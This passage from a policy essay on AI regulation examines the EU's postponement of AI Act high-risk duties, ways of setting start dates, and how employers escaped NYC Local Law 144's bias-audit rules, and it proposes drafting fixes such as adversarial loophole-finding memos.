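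The member states' governments preferred certainty. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Council of the EU made the two long-stop dates fixed in its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. The technology law society SCL reports in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the two failed to agree in April but reached agreement in early May. With August so close, they treated the dates "with utmost priority", in the Council's words.

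The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, repeats the Commission's reasons almost word for word but drops the trigger. Under the amended Article 113, the main high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council add that, to "avoid further delays", the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". Recitals are not binding, and this one sets no consequence for being late. The Commission does have some specific deadlines. It must, for example, publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers monitor their systems after sale, which leaves providers of the listed uses three months to apply it.

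The amendment also created new work, since the Commission's separate AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, had warned that moving AI rules into product laws could "delay the implementation of harmonized standards in those sectors" (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force "as a matter of urgency" on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it and six days before the original duties would have applied. A company that wanted to obey the law on 2 August had to keep preparing through most of July or rely on the amendment taking effect in time.

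### Unready institutions or successful lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, attribute the delay to industry pressure instead. They conclude that the Commission's simplification packages "are born out of corporate lobby groups' wish-lists", as Soares quotes them. On this view, the missing standards were an excuse for a delay that industry already wanted. Eva Simon, writing for the rights group Liberties, similarly argues that the proposal would give Big Tech "exactly what it has been lobbying for".

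Governments, standards bodies and the Commission had all missed deadlines, and in June 2026 the harmonised standards and many national authorities were still not in place. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer at Reed Smith, considers the delay necessary. He told TechTarget (*EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, 2026) that the Act "defines the outcomes", while the standards are meant to give organisations a clear list of steps for complying.

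Which duties legislators postponed is better evidence of why they did so than anyone's stated reasons. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, although they bind some of the largest technology companies. Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025) mentions reports that the US Mission to the EU had formally lobbied against the code of practice for these models. If pressure alone had decided the matter, legislators would probably have postponed these rules too. They could have moved the date when the Commission's enforcement powers began, August 2026, even though the duties already applied. The difference fits the official explanation, because model developers had a finished code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems had no standards.

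Late guidance does not force a postponement if legislators are willing to let companies manage without it. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on the transparency rules on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began, but the EU kept the start date for most of them.

The case that lobbying caused the delay starts with access and money. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with NGOs. Their *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) puts the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Verdict also cites a letter from 46 chief executives. Slaughter and May link the delay to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration.

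How the Commission gathered evidence is a further reason for suspicion. The organisers of a "reality check" used electronic polls to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares about a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. Polls like these cannot distinguish duties that companies dislike from duties they are unable to perform.

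Counts of lobbying meetings and figures for lobbying budgets show access and effort, but not results. Business may have had most of the meetings even in years when the Commission refused to delay anything. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl use a better method, comparing the Commission's drafts with lobbying papers article by article. In data protection law, for example, the trade association DigitalEurope asked for a narrower definition of personal data, and the Commission proposed much the same change. This method is less useful for a start date, because a firm with a real problem and a firm with an excuse would ask for the same delay.

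The breadth of the delay is stronger evidence of industry's influence. It covers deployers' duties to keep logs and assign staff to oversee a system. These duties do not require a notified body, and many deployers could start on them without a harmonised standard. The proposal also relieved companies of their duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and removed the duty to register systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk despite their use in a listed field. Neither change had much to do with late standards. A Commission official nevertheless insisted that "Simplification is not deregulation", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025). Parliament and Council kept both duties in a weaker form.

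The European Commission also gave little weight to the harm the delay would do to the people the Act protects. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments altered neither which systems the Act covers nor what it requires of them. But the delayed requirements will not yet protect a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027.

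Each explanation probably accounts for part of the delay. Without enough notified bodies, the EU could hardly have avoided some postponement for regulated products and biometric systems. No such obstacle forced it to postpone deployers' duties, or to choose delay over common specifications and faster guidance. Industry pressure more likely explains those choices. Even legislators who doubt the lobbyists' sincerity have reason to close the gaps early, because real gaps strengthen the lobbyists' case for delay.

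### Five ways to set the start date

Delay saves money for the firms that would have to comply. By the CEPS-led study's estimate, compliance costs €29,277 a year for each high-risk system, so a 16-month delay saves a provider about €39,000 per system, less whatever it would have spent anyway. For each way of setting the date, a drafter should ask who gains if the preparatory work goes slowly, and whether they can slow it down.

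| Timing rule | Who gains from slowness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Firms, if they expect the legislature to give way | Firms pay for other people's lateness |
| Start after a finding of readiness | Firms, and an agency that would rather not enforce the duty | The duty may never start |
| Finding of readiness with a long-stop date | The same parties, but only until the long-stop | Firms cannot plan for a definite date, and the gap may still be open at the end |
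| Phases, with the easiest duties first | Firms that face the later duties | The hardest duties may matter most and are easy to drop |
| Capacity first, mandate later | Opponents of any mandate | The duty needs a second vote |

#### Fixed date

A fixed date lets companies plan, and it works well if the legislature has checked that everything else can be ready by then. The date is more credible if the statute also provides for delays. For example, if no standard exists a year before the date, the statute could require the regulator to publish an interim method within three months. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write common specifications but did not require it to.

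#### Finding of readiness

A trigger with no final date suits public projects that can wait for funding, such as California's planned computing cluster. It works less well for duties on companies, because the companies may control whether the trigger is met. Auditors cannot learn to audit frontier developers without access to the developers' staff and records. If the audit duty began only once enough auditors were competent, a developer could postpone it by refusing to cooperate with trial audits.

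#### Long-stop date

A long-stop limits this advantage, provided that the drafter settles three details. The statute should list what must exist, such as three independent firms that can each staff a full audit. Somebody who is not responsible for the late work should make the finding. (Under the EU proposal, the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were adequate.)

The statute should also specify what happens if auditors or standards are still missing at the deadline. For frontier audits, if a developer had approached every qualified firm and none would take the work, the state could appoint a small team to check the developer's records at the developer's expense. Developers would then gain much less from a shortage of auditors.

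#### Phases

Illinois already phases in its duties, with incident reports starting a year before the framework and the audit. A finer schedule would start each duty once the things it depends on are in place. Developers could keep records from the first day, publish a framework six months later and be audited once they had a year of records.

The EU also staggered the AI Act, but mostly by type of system, so easy and difficult duties for high-risk systems started at the same time. If legislators had separated them, deployers could have started keeping logs in August 2026 while providers waited for standards. However, few people defend a duty that is years away. An early version of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030, and the bill's supporters dropped the audit requirement before the vote.

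#### Capacity first

California has chosen to approve verifiers before requiring developers to hire any. This avoids punishing companies for a verifier shortage they did not cause, but it also means developers lose nothing if the scheme is slow. The state could make up for some of the missing demand for verifiers by paying for trial audits.

For a frontier audit, a combination is probably best. The state would fund trial audits in the first year while developers keep records and publish their frameworks. Compulsory audits would start nine months after an independent finding that enough auditors exist, or three years after enactment at the latest. Nine months gives a developer time to choose an auditor and prepare its records, and the three-year limit sets a date after which it can no longer benefit from waiting.

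### Whether a feasibility test gives opponents a veto

Supporters of regulation have good reason to distrust these checks. If firms train auditors only once a law forces companies to hire them, there will be too few auditors before almost any vote on a new audit duty, and opponents need only point to the shortage. The more ambitious the duty, the easier it is to show that nobody can yet perform it, so legislatures would end up passing only rules that companies already follow.

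This objection is right about some gaps. The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, came out on time. If a committee had refused to act until there were experienced platform auditors, it would have been waiting for people to gain experience in work that no one was yet hiring them to do.

Market demand does not fill every gap. The AI Act legally required member states to appoint authorities, but most were late. Ministries had no commercial reason to hurry, because manufacturers could not pay them to act sooner and they did not lose customers by waiting. Demand alone also cannot settle how to measure "unreasonable risk". A committee should therefore sort the gaps by who can close them. It can leave some to the market if it allows enough time, but it has to give public bodies money and deadlines. Where a scientific method is missing, the committee may have to change the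 duty.

Avoiding the question of whether a statute can be carried out also leaves opponents with much the same power to delay it after enactment. When companies and officials raised the gaps in the AI Act in 2025, the main duties were nine months away and postponing them was the easiest response. Before the vote in 2024, the same evidence could have led legislators to choose a later date, separate the deployers' duties or pay for the experts who were writing the standards. These options would have given the Act's supporters more ways to keep what they cared about.

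The test would be harder to abuse under a rule that anyone who reports a gap must give a date and a cost for closing it. Suppose a trade association testifies that there are no qualified auditors for frontier models. Under the rule, it has to state how many are needed, how long training them would take and what it would cost. An estimate of "forty people, 18 months and $4 million" gives the committee a start date and a budget line. If the association thinks nobody can ever close the gap, it has to name the missing method or knowledge, and the committee can ask researchers to assess that claim. If it offers no estimate, the committee can record the objection and leave the date unchanged.

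Opponents will be tempted to exaggerate, so the committee can ask for a second estimate from someone who wants to sell the service and will probably err in the other direction. If developers say 36 months and an audit firm says 12, the committee could ask both which step takes the extra two years. It should also disregard any gap that the objector could close itself. For example, a developer that complains that outsiders don't understand its systems could give some of them access.

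Supporters can also abuse the rule by promising dates that are too early. The Commission gave standards bodies less than two years for work that usually takes three, and nobody had to justify the difference. Each estimate should therefore include a comparison, such as how long the last similar standard or licensing scheme took. The committee should publish the estimates with the forecasters' names, so that a later legislature can see whose forecasts to trust.

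The rule still gives opponents some ways to block a bill. An appropriations committee can stop a bill over its cost, so an honest but high cost estimate may defeat a duty that would have been worth the money. A legislature can reduce that risk by treating the findings as advice, as the Dutch parliament does with its implementation test. A majority could then still vote for an audit requirement before the auditors exist, and base its start date and budget on how long it will take to train them.

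## How gaps let firms avoid a duty

A legislature has to vote for a postponement, so everyone can see it happen. A firm can also escape a duty that is fully in force, without breaking the law and often without anyone noticing. It can do so in four main ways, each of which depends on a different weakness in the text:

- It decides that the rule does not apply to it. This works if the firm judges its own coverage and nobody else has the facts to disagree.
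- It uses an exemption meant for hard cases. This works if the firm can make its own case look hard.
- It enters the market before the duty starts. This works if the law exempts whatever is already on sale.
- It does what the text requires without achieving what the legislature wanted. This works if the text measures the wrong thing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 to reduce discrimination by software that screens job applicants. The law took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

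The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 makes employers publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

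The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its rules. According to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its score or ranking:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other factor;
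- lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Coverage therefore depends on how the employer makes decisions as well as on what the software does. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The law applies to the one that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for experience and an interview, but not to the one that weights all three equally. An applicant whom both reject will not be able to tell which employer the law covers.

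### Why a missing audit was not a violation

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After Wright and colleagues had checked the results and written to the employers, the count was:

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
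| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 380 broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might still have been looking for an auditor. An employer might also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, so they can't count the employers that failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

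Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools is lawful and may help applicants if the tools were biased, but the law does not require anyone to measure the bias of the people who replace them.

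Some employers apparently went beyond lawful avoidance and withheld audit results they were required to publish. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to publish the result. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level.

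These clients had a reason to keep quiet, because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue them. If the city fined an employer the maximum $1,500 every day for one violation, the fines would total $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more. The law therefore leaves an employer that discloses a bad result worse off than one that hides it.

### What the auditors and the Comptroller found

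For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and read the 46 public comments that the city received in January 2023 on the last draft of its rules. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and the city did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments, so they were not neutral, but the written warnings predate the results.

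The auditors had trouble getting data, because the law binds employers while the software vendors often hold the records. Even when they had the data, they had a lot of freedom in how they used it. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

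*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom makes it easier for a lenient auditor to please a client.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the compliance reviews. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place.

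*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, reports only two complaints in two years. It also says that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. If that is right, the loose definition cannot be the only reason the law is weak, because a more careful inspector could have found several problems under the existing wording. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

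Better inspections will help less with employers that publish nothing. To find out whether such an employer should have had an audit, an official needs to see how its recruiters use the software, but Wright and colleagues found that the law gives the department no power to check this.

### What a reader of the bill could have seen

| Provision | What it allowed | Could a reader have seen the problem? |
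|---|---|---|
| Only tools that "substantially assist" a decision count | Employers can declare themselves exempt | Yes, by asking who else could check how a recruiter uses a score |
| Employers publish on their own websites, with no central register | A missing report goes unnoticed | Yes, by asking how an official would list the employers that had not published |
| Ratios must be public, but there is no minimum and no protection from lawsuits | Hiding a bad result can cost less than publishing it | Probably, if an employment lawyer compared the fine with the cost of a lawsuit |
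| The duty falls on employers and not vendors | Auditors struggle to get data | Yes, by working back from the auditor's first request |
| Enforcement relies on complaints | Employers face little scrutiny | Yes, because applicants rarely know which software rejected them |
| Audits of scoring tools count applicants above the median score | A tool can look fair when its top choices are not | Only in the later rules, where a statistician might have noticed |

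The city had reason to regulate employers rather than vendors, because many vendors are based elsewhere and outside its power. It could still have barred employers from using a tool unless the vendor agreed to supply the data.

The last row in the table shows a measure that misses its purpose. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The rates are 51% and 49%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.96. But the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. The impact ratio for interviews is 3% / 7%, or 0.43. The employer complies with the rules by publishing the 0.96 figure, which gives applicants a false impression.

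The number of published audits later grew only slightly. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications. Not all of that software scores or ranks applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data. Ratios that looked acceptable could often have been below 0.8, depending on how the tools treated those applicants.

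### When a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains an exemption for a real difficulty. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

- The new model is similarly safe or safer, with regard to the risk in question, than a suitable reference model.
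- The developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

A developer that relies on having failed to find a qualified evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. An evaluator qualifies only if it has expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and agrees to protect any confidential information it needs to see.

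Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, and the Illinois audit law lacks one. But the European developer has a lot of influence over whether its search succeeds, because it sets the fee, the start date and the confidentiality terms. If it offers a low fee for work that must begin next week, it may get no applicants even when qualified evaluators exist. It also decides whether any applicants are good enough. If the search fails, the developer itself weighs the resulting uncertainty against a level of acceptable risk that it has largely set.

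A developer may offer evaluators poor terms without acting in bad faith, simply because it is rushing to release a model. A regulator would need to see the offer to tell whether the developer failed to find an evaluator because too few were available or because its terms were unattractive. The code could require the developer to send the AI Office its terms, a list of applicants and its reasons for rejecting each one. The exemption would not apply if another developer had hired an evaluator for similar work on better terms.

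The exemption could also expire. A developer that released a model without an outside evaluation would have to keep looking for an evaluator and complete the evaluation within, say, 90 days of finding one. A shortage of evaluators would then only delay the evaluation.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act protects companies from having to rebuild products they sold before the rules applied. A high-risk system already on the market comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 even if they don't change.

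The EU gave companies more time to qualify products for this exemption when it moved the start date of the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027. Soares quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system that reaches the market before the new date "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

Suppose companies release 25 new hiring systems a month, and each year one in five of the systems still exempt changes enough to come under the Act. A 16-month delay would exempt 400 more systems. After three years, about 205 of them (0.8^3, or 51%) would still be exempt because the standards were written late.

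Companies may also release products early to qualify. At the CEPS-led study's estimate of €29,277 a year, a provider would save about €146,000 per system over five years. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive is strongest for the riskier systems, because they carry the most obligations. Lagodinsky is a critic of the delay, and his prediction may overstate the effect. A provider might still choose to comply if its customers demand it or it expects to redesign the product soon.

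The exemption can also discourage improvements. Suppose a provider learns that its exempt hiring system rejects too many older applicants. If fixing this requires a significant design change, the provider has to pay for the fix and then for full compliance. It can avoid both costs by leaving the system unchanged.

The Act handles older general-purpose models better. As adopted in 2024, it gave developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A company gains at most two years by releasing a model early under such a rule. A legislature could set a similar deadline for high-risk systems, or exempt only the copies that customers already use and apply the duty to new contracts. Either rule would give firms time to adapt, but the law would eventually cover systems in wide use.

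### When two failing tools produce a passing result

A rule can also fail because of how it combines results. Suppose an employer uses one tool for sales jobs and another for office jobs, and each tool screens 100 men and 100 women.

| Tool | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 30 | 0.6 for women |
| Office | 30 | 50 | 0.6 for men |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

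Each tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures look perfectly fair. If the audit rule allowed the employer to combine tools, it could publish those figures without reporting a false number. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque aggregation of data as a fault in real audits under Local Law 144.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when a regulator can prevent this kind of result. In its model, a provider knows whether its system complies, but the regulator sees only how the system behaves on a sample of cases. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, based on the sample results. The regulator wants a menu that makes entry profitable for every provider that complies and unprofitable for all others.

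Under a simple licence, a provider pays a fee, then earns the cap if its system passes a test and nothing otherwise. If the fee is €1 million and the cap is €20 million, a non-compliant provider with a 4% chance of passing expects to earn €0.8 million, so it stays out. With a 6% chance, it expects €1.2 million and enters. To keep non-compliant providers out, the test must pass them at most 5% of the time, which is the fee divided by the cap. If a frontier model could earn €10 billion and the fee were €10 million, the limit would be 0.1%, so a more valuable market needs a more accurate test or a larger fee.

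Singh and colleagues' main result is that a menu with no errors in either direction exists only if every random mixture of failing results also fails. (There is also a technical condition about results exactly on the boundary.) A limit on average error meets the mixture condition. If the limit is 5%, no mixture of a tool with 6% errors and one with 8% can pass. The four-fifths rule does not meet the condition when the rule protects both men and women, as the two hiring tools show. Checklists of several requirements usually don't either, even if each requirement would work alone.

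A regulator with such a rule has to compromise. It can treat the mixtures as failures too, but this excludes some providers that comply. Or it can replace the accuracy for the worst-served group with another measure, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups. For the employer in the example, a city could simply require a separate report for each tool.

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on two image classifiers that had to distinguish land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on the picture's background, which the regulator wanted to prevent. That classifier never earned back its entry fee of 15 units, while the better one earned the maximum of 250. This supports the mathematics, but the researchers had defined in advance what counted as a failure, and defining failure is often the hardest part of writing an AI law.

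The other assumptions also limit what a legislature can take from the result. Providers in the model know whether they comply and care only about expected profit, but a frontier developer may not know how dangerous its AI model is. The AI laws described so far do not tie a company's revenue to its test results. Some also give the checker more information than the model assumes, such as the internal records an Illinois auditor can see. The result is still useful as a warning, and a committee can ask a statistician whether two systems that each fail a draft requirement could pass if someone combined their results.

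### Asking teams to find the cheapest way to do nothing

A committee can look for all these weaknesses by asking people to exploit them on paper. It gives the draft to three teams and keeps them apart. Each team includes a lawyer and someone who has worked in the industry that the bill would regulate. The teams advise an imaginary company that wants to change as little as possible, spend as little as possible and stay within the law. After a week, each team submits a memo that states:

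- which clause it relies on;
- what the company would do and what this would cost;
- what an official would be able to see from outside;
- the best argument that the plan is unlawful.

The committee then compares the cost of avoidance with the cost of compliance. Suppose a bias audit costs an employer $50,000 a year. A team reading New York's definition could suggest that recruiters give the software's score the same weight as the interview and the CV, and that they follow and document that policy. If the new procedure costs $2,000, most employers that dislike the audit will adopt it, and the clause needs to be fixed. If the cheapest way to avoid the audit costs $45,000, the committee can probably leave the clause alone. If two teams independently find the same plan, companies' own lawyers will find it quickly.

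Wright and colleagues suggest changing the New York definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by changing their internal policies. A common repository for audit reports would also make it easier to see which employers had published one.

The teams should then search the revised wording, because a repair can create a new way to avoid the duty. Another group should look for harmless firms that the new wording covers by accident. For example, a broad definition might include a spreadsheet that adds up the marks from a typing test. If the committee exempts spreadsheets, a vendor may deliver its scores in one to avoid the duty, so the teams should search the exemption for gaps too.

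For a bill that requires audits of frontier developers, the memos and repairs might look like this:

| What a team proposes | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Move the model to a subsidiary whose revenue is below the threshold | Count the revenue of all affiliates, as Illinois does |
| Offer auditors poor terms and report that none accepted | Make the developer disclose its offer, and let the state appoint an auditor |
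| Release the next model a week before the duty starts | Cover every model still on sale six months after the start date |
| Promise very little in the safety framework and keep the promise | List the tests that every framework must include |

This method can find only the plans that the teams think of, and nobody has shown how well it predicts what companies will do. New York's public comments are the closest thing to a test of it. Several groups warned in January 2023 that employers would declare themselves exempt, and before the end of the year 23 of 26 employers told researchers that the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 were no doubt right, but the city had kept the wording that made it impossible to check which ones.

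Lawmakers therefore need to respond to these warnings. The committee could require the bill's sponsor to answer each memo in writing before the vote, either by changing the clause or by explaining why the plan it describes would fail. The committee should publish the memos only after it has fixed the gaps, because companies could otherwise use them to avoid the duty.
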